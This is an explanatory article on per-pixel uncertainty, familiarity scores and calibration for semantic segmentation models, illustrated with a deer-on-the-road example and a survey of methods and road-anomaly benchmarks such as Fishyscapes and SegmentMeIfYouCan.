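# Calibrated per-pixel uncertainty and familiarity scores for dense vision models

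## What a per-pixel score claims

In dense prediction, a computer vision model outputs one value for every pixel of an image. In semantic segmentation, the value is a label from a fixed list, such as road, car or sky. In depth estimation, it is a distance. The model gives every pixel a value even where the image shows things that never appeared in its training images, and the output doesn't mark those pixels. Since about 2015, researchers have therefore worked on adding a score at each pixel for how far to trust its value. Some of these scores measure confidence in the value, while others measure familiarity, meaning how closely the pixel's content resembles the training data.

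Driving was an early motivation for estimating uncertainty in vision models. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) opens with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted-driving car's perception system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. Kendall and Gal argued that the system might have made a better decision if it had assigned high uncertainty to the erroneous prediction, but whether it would have depends on what the uncertainty score means.

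### A deer on the road

Most segmentation models for street scenes are trained on Cityscapes, a collection of annotated street photographs with 19 evaluation classes, none of them an animal. As Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, such a model cannot label a pixel "none of these", and it tends to be overconfident on objects missing from its training data. If a deer is standing in the road, the model labels its pixels as person, vegetation, or a patchwork of several classes. The problem has persisted through several generations of models, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) is motivated by the same limitation of predefined labels.

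The network reaches its label in stages. For each pixel it computes a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the pixel and its surroundings. A final layer turns the feature vector into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁ to z_K into numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The class with the largest p_k becomes the label, and that largest value is the softmax confidence. If the logits at a deer pixel are 6 for person, 2 for rider and 1 for vegetation, with the other classes far below, the confidence in "person" is 0.98. At a pixel on the blurred edge between road and pavement, the logits might be 5.2 for road, 5.0 for pavement and 0 for vegetation, which gives "road" a confidence of 0.55. The mislabelled deer therefore gets a much higher confidence than a road edge of a kind common in the training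 set. This can happen because softmax only compares the classes with one another. Subtracting 10 from every logit at the deer pixel would leave the confidence at 0.98, even though every class would then fit worse.

The usual names for the difference between the two pixels, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, come from Kendall and Gal. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the image, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. More training data reduces only the epistemic kind, and enough will remove it. On street scenes from the CamVid dataset, their model showed higher aleatoric uncertainty along object boundaries and on distant objects. In one case where the model missed a footpath, only the epistemic uncertainty rose.

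*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues, 2021) shows a similar case with different scores. It compares softmax entropy, which is high when the softmax outputs are spread evenly over the classes, with a density that measures how common a pixel's feature vector was in training. In one photograph, the network mislabelled a large patch. Entropy was high only at the edges of objects, while the density was low across the whole patch. The photograph was chosen as an illustration, and nobody had labelled the patch as unfamiliar, so it is good evidence that the failure occurs but doesn't show how often.

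### Three claims

A number printed over the deer could stand for any of these statements:

- "This label is probably right."
- "This pixel resembles the training data."
- "Only 5% of familiar pixels look this odd."

Call them the correctness claim, the familiarity claim and the error-rate claim.

The correctness claim covers errors from every cause, including both ambiguity and ignorance. The correctness score should be near zero on the deer, since no label on the list is right. The familiarity claim does not depend on the label. A pixel is familiar if training represented its content and unfamiliar otherwise (papers use the terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution"). A familiarity score only has to separate familiar from unfamiliar content at some threshold. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) notes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that such scores in general need not be probabilities or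 even have an upper limit.

The road edge is familiar but the model is uncertain there, so a familiarity score should be high and a correctness score middling. The deer is unfamiliar, but the model is confident about it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured both mismatches on whole images. Some photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, contain several things that each deserve a label. Models are unsure about these photographs even though they come from the dataset the models were trained on. When one was paired with an unfamiliar image, scores computed from the logits ranked the unfamiliar image as the odder of the two only about 60% of the time. For the opposite mismatch, where the model is confident about an unfamiliar image, the same scores did no better than chance at telling pictures of striped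 textures, which were not in the training set, from ordinary ImageNet pictures.

Scores computed from feature vectors can fail too. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard measure of distance in feature space ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image 53.7% of the time. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. A familiarity score computed from features therefore measures resemblance as the network represents it, which may differ from what a person would see.

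Epistemic uncertainty is also not the same as unfamiliarity, though many papers use it to detect unfamiliar inputs. Kendall and Gal held that epistemic uncertainty can identify examples from outside the training data and that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited familiar data a model becomes certain of its parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes even though unfamiliar inputs, such as deer, still exist. They demonstrated this by treating only the last, linear layer as uncertain, so that a modest number of parameters determined the predictions for every input. Epistemic uncertainty may not vanish in the same way in a large network if the data don't fully determine its weights. The objection still seems a sound warning against treating the two terms as synonyms.

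Theory also gives reason to expect that no single score is best for every use. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal score for each use. For separating unfamiliar from familiar inputs, it is the probability of the input among unfamiliar inputs divided by its probability among familiar ones, which does not depend on the model's mistakes. For deciding which predictions to withhold, it is the expected error of the prediction. In the paper's benchmark of fourteen methods on image datasets with repeated human labels, some methods ranked near the top on one criterion and near the bottom on another. The benchmark used whole images, not pixels, but the theory does not depend on that difference.

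The error-rate claim converts a familiarity score into a frequency. It compares a new pixel with familiar pixels from a calibration set, meaning labelled images kept out of training and used to adjust scores. If 500 of 10,000 familiar pixels look at least as odd as the new one, the claim is 5%. Much of its appeal is that it needs no examples of unfamiliar objects.

The same number is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the pixel is unfamiliar. Chan and colleagues assembled 327 road photographs in which obstacles cover 0.12% of all pixels and obstacle-free road covers 39.08%. The remaining pixels are not scored, so about 300 of every 100,000 scored pixels show an obstacle. A threshold that flags 5% of the road pixels flags nearly 5,000 of them. Even if it also flags every obstacle pixel, about 94 of every 100 flagged pixels are plain road.

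### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence in its predictions and how often they are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a fraction p of the predictions made with confidence p are correct. For example, 80% of the pixels given a confidence of 0.8 should be labelled correctly. Testing this requires a large set of labelled pixels, because the prediction at any single pixel is either right or wrong.

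The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the n pixels into bins by confidence. In each bin B_m, compute the accuracy, acc(B_m), and the mean confidence, conf(B_m). Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of pixels:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a model labels 900 pixels with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 90% of them right, and labels another 100 with a confidence of 0.60 and gets 50% right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.05 in the first group and 0.10 in the second. Weighted by the share of pixels in each group, the average gap is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.055, so the model is overconfident by an average of 5.5 percentage points.

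An average of this kind can hide large errors on unfamiliar pixels. If 45 of the 900 confident pixels belong to the deer and all 45 are mislabeled, the other 855 include all 810 correct labels, which gives them an accuracy of 94.7% against a stated 95%. The confidence is then almost perfectly calibrated on familiar content and off by 0.95 on the deer, but the gap for the whole bin is only 0.05. When obstacles are as rare as in the road photographs of Chan and colleagues, they barely affect the ECE. A model that was perfectly calibrated on road and gave every obstacle pixel a confidence of 0.95 in some wrong label would have an ECE of about 0.003. A low ECE over all pixels is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

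A calibrated score can also be uninformative. Valdenegro-Toro describes a classifier whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy. The example model labels 860 of its 1,000 pixels correctly, so a constant confidence of 0.86 would bring the ECE to zero without showing where the errors are.

### Ranking

Most papers on unfamiliar objects instead measure whether the score ranks unfamiliar pixels above familiar ones. The score is reversed if necessary so that higher means less familiar, and every pixel above a chosen threshold is flagged. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of unfamiliar pixels that are flagged. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are unfamiliar. The false-positive rate is the share of familiar pixels that are flagged. Lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest traces curves of these quantities, and three summaries of those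 curves are common in the literature.

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A score that orders pixels at random has an AP equal to the share of unfamiliar pixels, which is about 0.003 on the road photographs. Chan and colleagues made AP their main pixel-level measure because it emphasizes the rare class.

AUROC is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar pixel gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 however rare unfamiliar pixels are, so a method with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms.

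FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar pixels. Unlike the error-rate claim, which fixes the false-alarm rate and needs only familiar pixels, FPR95 fixes the catch rate, so computing it requires labelled unfamiliar pixels. Li and colleagues use the nearly identical name FPR@95 for the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of *familiar* ones.

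All three measures depend only on the order of the scores. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves this for AUROC by writing it as a count over all pairs of one positive and one negative example. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores preserves their order and any ties, so each pair contributes the same amount as before. The argument extends to AP and FPR95 because each threshold on the old scores has a matching threshold on the new scores that flags the same pixels, and precision, recall and false-positive rate depend only on which pixels are flagged.

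Calibration has no such protection. We can see this in the example model if we now look for its 140 wrongly labelled pixels and count low confidence as odd.

| Confidence on the 900 pixels | Confidence on the 100 pixels | ECE | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.055 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.121 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

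The first three rows differ by strictly increasing rescalings, so their ranking is identical, but their calibration error ranges from zero to more than twice the original. The last row merges the two groups, which is not a strictly increasing rescaling, and its ranking falls to chance even though its ECE is perfect. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives an extreme example, a model that outputs just under 0.5 for every negative case and just over 0.5 for every positive one. It ranks every positive case above every negative one, but its probabilities are all wrong by almost 0.5.

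A high published AP or AUROC is not evidence that a score of 0.9 means 90%, because both metrics depend only on how the scores rank the pixels. A strictly increasing correction fitted on a calibration set can therefore repair the scores without changing the ranking. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted constant, is nearly such a correction, but with more than two classes it can swap the order of some pixels.

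## Confidence read from the network's own output, from 2015

A segmentation network already produces a logit for every class at every pixel, so scores computed from those logits need almost no extra computation. They also need no record of the training data. Softmax confidence is the best known of these scores, but it is 0.98 for the mislabelled deer. Two obvious ways to try to improve on it are to compute a different score from the same logits, or to run more than one version of the network and compare the results.

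### Scores from a single pass

Entropy uses all the softmax outputs instead of only the largest:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when K classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, it is 0.13 at the deer pixel and 0.71 at the road edge. Like softmax confidence, entropy therefore wrongly ranks the road edge as the odder pixel.

Other scores skip the softmax. The simplest is the largest logit, and a smoother relative is the log-sum-exp:

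L(z) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Papers usually use −L, called the energy, so that a high energy marks an unfamiliar pixel. L lies between the largest logit and that logit plus log K. For the 19 Cityscapes classes, log K is about 2.9.

Both scores keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax cancels. For example, subtracting 10 from every logit at the deer pixel lowers L from 6.0 to −4.0. This helps only if unfamiliar objects lower the logits. With the original values, L is 6.0 at the deer and 5.8 at the road edge, so the deer still gets the more familiar score.

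### Dropout and ensembles

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training images about equally well. If those settings give different predictions for a pixel, the training data don't determine its label. A Bayesian neural network represents this uncertainty with a probability distribution over the weights, but nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a large network.

*Bayesian SegNet* (Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla, 2015) applied to segmentation an approximation of Bayesian inference that takes little computation. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. The method leaves dropout on after training and runs each image through the network many times, switching off a different random half of the units in certain layers on each pass. The average softmax output is the prediction, and the variance across passes, averaged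 over the classes, is the uncertainty. On the CamVid street scenes, accuracy overtook that of an ordinary single pass after about six passes and stopped improving after about 40. The uncertainty was high at the borders of objects and on classes that look alike, such as cyclists and pedestrians, which are cases of ambiguity at least as much as of missing knowledge.

Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, used two quantities that are meant to separate the two. Let p^(t) be the softmax output of pass t, and p̄ the average over T passes. The predictive entropy is the entropy of the average. The mutual information is what remains after subtracting the average entropy of the individual passes:

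H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k

I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p^(t))

Predictive entropy is meant to capture the total uncertainty, the subtracted term its aleatoric part, and mutual information its epistemic part. Three simple cases with two classes show how they behave:

| Output of the passes | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of a pass | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass gives road 0.5, pavement 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
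| Half give person 1, half give vegetation 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Every pass gives person 0.98, rider 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The last row could be the deer. Repeated passes expose a confident mistake only if they disagree about it.

Mukhoti and Gal tested the measures on Cityscapes. They divided the images into patches of 4 × 4 pixels and measured the share of wrongly labelled patches that had above-average uncertainty. The share was 71% for the softmax entropy of an ordinary network, 90% for predictive entropy with dropout, and 67% for mutual information. The lower figure for mutual information is expected because it leaves out ambiguity, which causes many errors. In their example images, mutual information was high inside objects that were hard for the network to classify, such as the bonnet of the camera car, while predictive entropy was also high along edges. The training and test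 images came from the same dataset, so the experiment provides evidence on the correctness claim but almost none on familiarity.

The split is disputed. *Laplacian Segmentation Networks Improve Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) presents the same split but cites several papers in which mutual information behaved inconsistently as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information is still used, for example in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which computes it from 30 dropout passes.

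An ensemble replaces the dropout passes with several networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights. The formulas stay the same. Ten networks take ten times as much compute to train and run as one.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar examples

An early test of these remedies on unfamiliar content used image classifiers. Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, wanted unfamiliar images that still had a correct label, unlike the deer. They split existing datasets so that training covered only part of the variety within each class:

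- For recognizing gender from faces, the familiar faces were aged 18 to 59 and the novel ones were younger or older.
- For telling cats from dogs, they held out 3 of 12 cat breeds and 5 of 25 dog breeds.
- For sorting animals into mammals, birds, fishes and "herptiles" (reptiles and amphibians), they held out half of the subclasses.
- For detecting 20 kinds of object, the familiar and novel images came from two similar collections of photographs.

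When the gender classifier was at least 99% confident, it was wrong 0.47% of the time on familiar ages and 6.0% of the time on novel ages, a more than twelvefold rise. Its overall error rate rose only about fivefold, from 2.8% to 14.7%. The results for cats and dogs were similar (0.39% and 5.3%). Between the two photograph collections, which differ much less, the rate of confident errors rose only from 0.22% to 0.55%.

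The remedies had very different effects on the gender task:

| Method | Wrong at 99% confidence, familiar | Wrong at 99% confidence, novel | ECE, familiar | ECE, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.47% | 6.0% | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 0.19% | 2.3% | 0.004 | 0.087 |
| Dropout | 0.50% | 6.8% | 0.012 | 0.111 |
| Dropout, temperature-scaled | 0.17% | 2.3% | 0.003 | 0.089 |
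| Ensemble of ten | 0.17% | 3.9% | 0.003 | 0.093 |
| Ensemble of ten, temperature-scaled | 0.13% | 1.0% | 0.009 | 0.077 |

Dropout alone did not reduce the confident errors, even in a version that also modelled noise in the data. Temperature scaling removed more than half of them, although Li and Hoiem had fitted it only on familiar faces. The ensemble of temperature-scaled networks was the best overall across the four tasks, but its calibration error was still about nine times as high on novel faces as on familiar ones.

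Li and Hoiem also tried raising the temperature further for images that a separate detector rated as novel. When they fitted this correction on familiar validation images, the detector's weight was usually zero, probably because those images contained too little novelty. When they deliberately broke the experiment's rules by including novel images in the fitting, the method beat the ensemble on the gender task. The calibration data therefore seems to be at least part of the problem, and they suggested collecting a small validation set from a different source than the training images.

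### The familiarity hypothesis

By 2022 the largest logit was matching more elaborate detectors of unfamiliar images. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, proposed an explanation. A logit is a weighted sum of the features f₁, f₂, … that the network computes:

z_k = Σ_j w_kj f_j

Many features respond to patterns common in the training classes, such as fur or wheels. An unfamiliar object activates fewer of these features, so the largest logit falls. On this account, the detector responds to the absence of familiar features, not to anything new in the image.

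Their first piece of evidence comes from a network trained on six of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Images of the six familiar classes strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for images of the other four classes.

A second experiment traced the fall in the logits to particular features. Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and tested it with seven others. To find the features that depended on the object, they blurred the objects in familiar images but left the backgrounds sharp. They then compared each feature's contribution to the logit in 857 images of unfamiliar objects with its average contribution in familiar ones. In the image with the lowest score, the logit was about 7.5 below the familiar average. Features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for 6.2 of that.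 Across all 857 images, features of this type explained nearly all the variation in the score.

They also tested three predictions:

- The largest logit should beat a score based on distance to the nearest class average in feature space, because the logit uses only the features relevant to each class. It did, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.597 on CIFAR-10. This is the weakest of the three results, since the distance score also assumes that every class has the same spread and may have failed for that reason.
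- Training on additional classes should help by providing more features that can be missing. Adding 80 classes to a ten-class problem raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.
- Hiding a familiar object should make it look unfamiliar. Blurring the familiar objects cut the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540, close to chance.

Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.878 on CIFAR-10, almost as high as the largest logit's, and the network's weights may explain why. Dietterich and Guyer found that each feature's weights summed to almost exactly zero over the classes. Apart from constant terms, the logits for any image therefore also sum to about zero, so they could not all drop by 10. When the logits sum to zero, the average of exp(z_k) is at least 1, so the softmax confidence cannot exceed exp(m)/K, where m is the largest logit. A low enough largest logit therefore forces the confidence down too.

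The hypothesis predicts several failures. A half-hidden pedestrian may set off a false alarm. An unfamiliar object beside a familiar one may go undetected, because the familiar object supplies the expected features. Scoring each pixel separately should reduce that problem but may not remove it, since a pixel's feature vector also depends on its surroundings. Dietterich and Guyer also expected deliberate tampering to be easy. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues confirmed this in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023), finding that small changes to an image easily raise its largest logit.

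Consistent with earlier results, a model trained on handwritten digits in *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) had more trouble rejecting handwritten characters, which share strokes with digits, than rejecting noise.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) accepts the hypothesis as a description of existing detectors but argues that those detectors don't use everything the network computes. For any one class, training leaves many weights close to zero. An unfamiliar object may strongly activate the corresponding features, but the near-zero weights attenuate that evidence before it reaches the logit. The paper's "attenuation hypothesis" is that a good detector needs the features both before and after this weighting.

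Their score joins the two into one long vector, C_k = [f, f ⊙ w_k], where ⊙ multiplies the entries pair by pair and k is the predicted class. It compares that vector with μ_k, the average for correctly classified training images of the class:

score = λ × ½ (1 + cos(C_k, μ_k))

Here λ is the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because COSTARR also uses stored averages, its score is not read from the output alone. For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 on familiar images and 8.14 on the unfamiliar images that looked most like the class to the network. The average COSTARR scores were proportionally much further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369.

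On a set of unfamiliar images chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet, COSTARR reached an accuracy of 0.693 with ResNet-50, an older network, and 0.788 with Hiera-H, a newer one, compared with 0.641 and 0.723 for the largest logit. This accuracy counts correct labels and correct rejections at a threshold fixed beforehand. It is less clear that the method needs both kinds of feature, because on a related measure with Hiera-H the unweighted features alone scored 0.809, the weighted ones alone 0.807 and the full method 0.812. Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret the score as an approximate probability that an image is both familiar and correctly labelled, but their derivation treats the rescaled logit as a probability, and they tested ranking and accuracy, not calibration. They tested only whole images, so the result may not carry over to pixels.

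### Evidential outputs

Evidential networks change what the output layer produces. Softmax gives one set of class probabilities, whereas an evidential network gives a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty*, applied this to street scenes. At each pixel, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each of C classes, and the rest follows from these amounts:

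α_k = e_k + 1,  S = Σ_k α_k,  p_k = α_k / S,  U = C / S

The values α_k define the Dirichlet distribution, p_k is the estimated probability of class k, and U is the uncertainty. With 19 classes and no evidence, S is 19, every class gets a probability of 1/19, and U is 1. If the network outputs 171 units of evidence for "person", S rises to 190, the probability of "person" is 0.91, and U falls to 0.1. If it instead divides the 171 units almost equally between road and pavement, each gets a probability of about 0.45, but U is still 0.1. The output can therefore distinguish an ambiguous pixel from one for which the network has no evidence.

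However, the formulas don't ensure that the network assigns little evidence to a deer. Brosch and colleagues trained only on Cityscapes, with a loss meant to discourage excess evidence. Its main term is the expected probability given to wrong classes, a simple case of the Wasserstein distance between distributions. They added a squared-error term, a term rewarding overlap with the true regions, and a penalty on moving away from the no-evidence state.

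They compared AP, here on a scale of 0 to 100, on three sets of road images. RoadAnomaly21 has unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene, while the other two have obstacles on the road.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 17.7 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Dropout | 28.9 | 4.9 | 36.8 |
| Softmax confidence | 28.0 | 15.7 | 30.1 |
| Softmax entropy | 30.0 | 28.4 | 47.1 |
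| Evidential, two loss terms | 54.3 | 30.7 | 50.4 |
| Evidential, all four loss terms | 43.6 | 2.8 | 53.6 |

The evidential network clearly improved on the baselines on RoadAnomaly21. On the other datasets, the gain was small or depended on the loss function. The full loss did best on LostAndFound, which Brosch and colleagues had used to choose its weights, but did very poorly on RoadObstacle21, with a reported score of 2.8. That score may be a misprint, because two settings of the full loss have identical figures on all five measures for RoadObstacle21. The network's ECE was 0.035 on familiar data, and Brosch and colleagues did not measure calibration on unfamiliar objects.

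The ensemble came last on all three sets, although ensembles had done best in Li and Hoiem's tests. Their task was different. They measured confidence in labels that could be right, while here the score must rank objects that have no right label. Dietterich and Guyer had predicted that modelling uncertainty about the weights would bring only modest gains if the underlying features respond to familiarity. The table is consistent with this prediction but is not a clean test of it, because the baselines may not all use the same network.

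### Confidence from large pretrained models

Another approach applies the simple scores to a much larger network. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) uses InternImage-L, a 256-million-parameter image model already adapted to segment Cityscapes, without further training. It groups each image's feature vectors into five clusters and calls a cluster unfamiliar if more than 30% of its pixels have a largest logit below 1.5.

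On RoadAnomaly, an earlier set of 60 images, it had an AP of 50.02 and an FPR95 of 61.55. A model half the size had 37.30 and 70.38, so scale appears to help, though the larger model's false-alarm rate is still high. An older method that standardizes the largest logit for each class had a lower AP, 25.82, but a better FPR95, 49.74. The best method in the comparison, which used additional training, had an AP of 95.21. Nayal and colleagues say their results are well short of the state of the art.

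In *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026) used a pretrained model for a narrower task, identifying which pixels are road. The model, SAM 2, outlines whatever region a user indicates with points or boxes. If ℓ is its logit for "road" at a pixel, the score is 1 − σ(ℓ), where σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + exp(−ℓ)) converts the logit into a number between 0 and 1. An obstacle should appear as a patch of high scores within the road.

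The result depended heavily on how the road was indicated. With a single point, the AP on LostAndFound was 4.5. Three points on the road and two above it raised the AP to 24.5, and adding a box around the lower 70% of the image raised it to 71.1. On RoadObstacle21, the method reached an AP of 51.3, compared with 30.7 for the best evidential network. On RoadAnomaly21, where many of the objects are off the road, its AP was only 14.6, about half that of plain softmax confidence.

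Manhole covers, lane markings and shadows still caused false alarms. To remove them, Varghese and colleagues estimated depth from the same photograph with a second pretrained model. They compared the median depth of each flagged region with that of a ring of road around it, and discarded the region if the two were nearly equal. This left the pixel scores, and hence AP and FPR95, unchanged. The F1 score for whole objects, which combines precision and recall, rose from 23.02 to 33.65 on SOS, a set of street videos with obstacles, but only from 48.89 to 49.58 on LostAndFound. The filter could also discard flat debris or a spill on the road.

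## Test images with labelled unfamiliar objects, from 2019

The AP of a single method can vary several-fold between test sets, as it did for the road detector built on SAM 2. The difference comes partly from the images and partly from the rules people used to label them.

Nobody can directly measure the correct uncertainty of a pixel, so Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, proposed testing uncertainty scores on a task with checkable answers. They took street scenes containing objects of kinds missing from the model's class list and measured how well a score picked out the pixels labelled as those objects. Later benchmarks kept this plan but changed the images and the labelling rules.

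### How a pixel comes to count as unfamiliar

For Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues cut objects of 12 kinds, such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes, out of Pascal VOC, a general photo collection, and pasted them into Cityscapes photographs. The pasted pixels are labelled unfamiliar and the rest familiar, except for areas outside the Cityscapes evaluation classes. Those areas are labelled "void" and excluded from the results because they may be borderline cases.

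Fishyscapes Lost & Found uses real objects. The original LostAndFound recordings show small items on German streets, filmed with the same setup as Cityscapes. Only the items and a coarse outline of the road were labelled, and children and bicycles were labelled as hazards even though Cityscapes contains both. Blum and colleagues removed the sequences with children and bicycles and labelled the remaining images in full, marking hazards as unfamiliar, anything in a Cityscapes class as familiar, and everything else as void. A third set, Fishyscapes Web, was designed to paste in objects newly found online every three months, so that nobody could tune a method to them in advance.

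Pasting objects into images is easy, but Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that the light often falls on a pasted object from the wrong direction, so a detector could learn to find edits. For their StreetHazards set, they placed 3D models in a driving simulator and rendered the whole scene with consistent lighting. Models train on 12 classes in three simulated towns. The test images come from two other towns and contain 250 inserted objects, including kangaroos, pirate ships and grandfather clocks. Every pixel of an inserted object counts as unfamiliar, even if the object is a fire engine or dump truck and "vehicle" is a training class.

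Their companion set, BDD-Anomaly, consists of real photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image containing any of three existing classes (motorcycle, bicycle and train) from the training data and used those 810 images as the test set.

Lis, Nakka and colleagues collected photographs from the web for the RoadAnomaly dataset, presented in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019). With help from a semi-automatic tool, they manually outlined animals, rocks, lost tyres, rubbish bins and construction equipment on or near the road. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) left the dataset out of its main experiments because 60 images seemed too few.

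SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark by Chan and colleagues, has two sets. RoadAnomaly21 adds 68 new photographs to RoadAnomaly and drops poor-quality images. A region is labelled familiar if it fits one of the 19 Cityscapes classes and unfamiliar if it clearly fits none of them. Mountains, water in the background, street lights and ambiguous cases are labelled void. In RoadObstacle21, anything surrounded by road is an obstacle, whether or not its class is known, and everything outside the road is void.

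In *MUAD*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) rendered synthetic street scenes and kept nine classes out of the training images: trains, motorcycles, bicycles, bears, cows, deer, moose, food stands and rubbish bags. In *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024) presented ADE-OoD, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes that aren't about driving. Its familiar classes are the 150 in ADE20k, a collection of annotated everyday scenes, and its unfamiliar objects include kites, pizza cutters and disc golf baskets.

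| Test set | Test images | Source | Ignored pixels | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | Cityscapes with pasted objects | Void areas of Cityscapes | Hidden |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 | Street recordings | Other content outside the Cityscapes classes | Hidden |
| StreetHazards | 1,500 | Simulator | None | Public |
| RoadAnomaly | 60 | Web | None | Public |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | Web | Some background, ambiguous cases | Hidden |
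| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | Photographs of obstacles on roads | Everything off the road | Hidden |
| MUAD | 6,501 | Rendered scenes | Pixels marked "ignore" | Hidden in a 2023 contest |
| ADE-OoD | 111 | ADE20k and OpenImages | None, but ambiguous images left out | Public |

The four hidden sets also come with small public samples for checking or tuning a method: 30 images for Static, 100 for Lost & Found, 10 for RoadAnomaly21 and 30 for RoadObstacle21. Participants in the contest described in *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (2023) received the MUAD test images without labels.

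Hiding the labels protects a benchmark only partly. SegmentMeIfYouCan publishes its test images, so anyone can see which objects a method must find. For Fishyscapes, Blum and colleagues withheld both the labels and the test images. They asked participants to submit programs, which they ran themselves.

### Unknown objects and new conditions

For a model trained on Cityscapes, papers often call an unknown object, such as a deer on the road, a semantic shift, and a known object in new conditions, such as a car in a snowstorm, a covariate shift. The benchmarks above label only unknown objects as unfamiliar, so they penalise a score that reacts to the snow, even though the model has never seen snow.

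Most of the test sets mix the two changes:

- Fishyscapes Static adds artificial fog to some images, and Lost & Found shows housing estates, industrial areas and car parks unlike the streets in Cityscapes.
- StreetHazards uses new towns and, as *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes, varied weather and times of day.
- RoadAnomaly and RoadAnomaly21 contain web photographs from many places.
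- RoadObstacle21 includes snow, night scenes and many road surfaces.
- ADE-OoD takes some of its images from a different collection than its training data.

BDD-Anomaly is the dataset that least mixes unfamiliar objects with other differences between training and test images, because both sets come from the same collection. At the other extreme, *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduced ComsAmy, which deliberately combines unknown objects with varied weather and complicated scenes.

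A detector's score can depend heavily on which images are in the test set. Chan and colleagues tested a detector that estimates how common a pixel's features were in training. Its average precision (AP) was 61.7 on LostAndFound, with the images of people and bicycles removed, but 0.8 on RoadObstacle21. Both datasets test detection of small objects on a road, although LostAndFound has clear weather and the Cityscapes camera setup. Chan and colleagues attributed the low score on RoadObstacle21 to its varied road surfaces.

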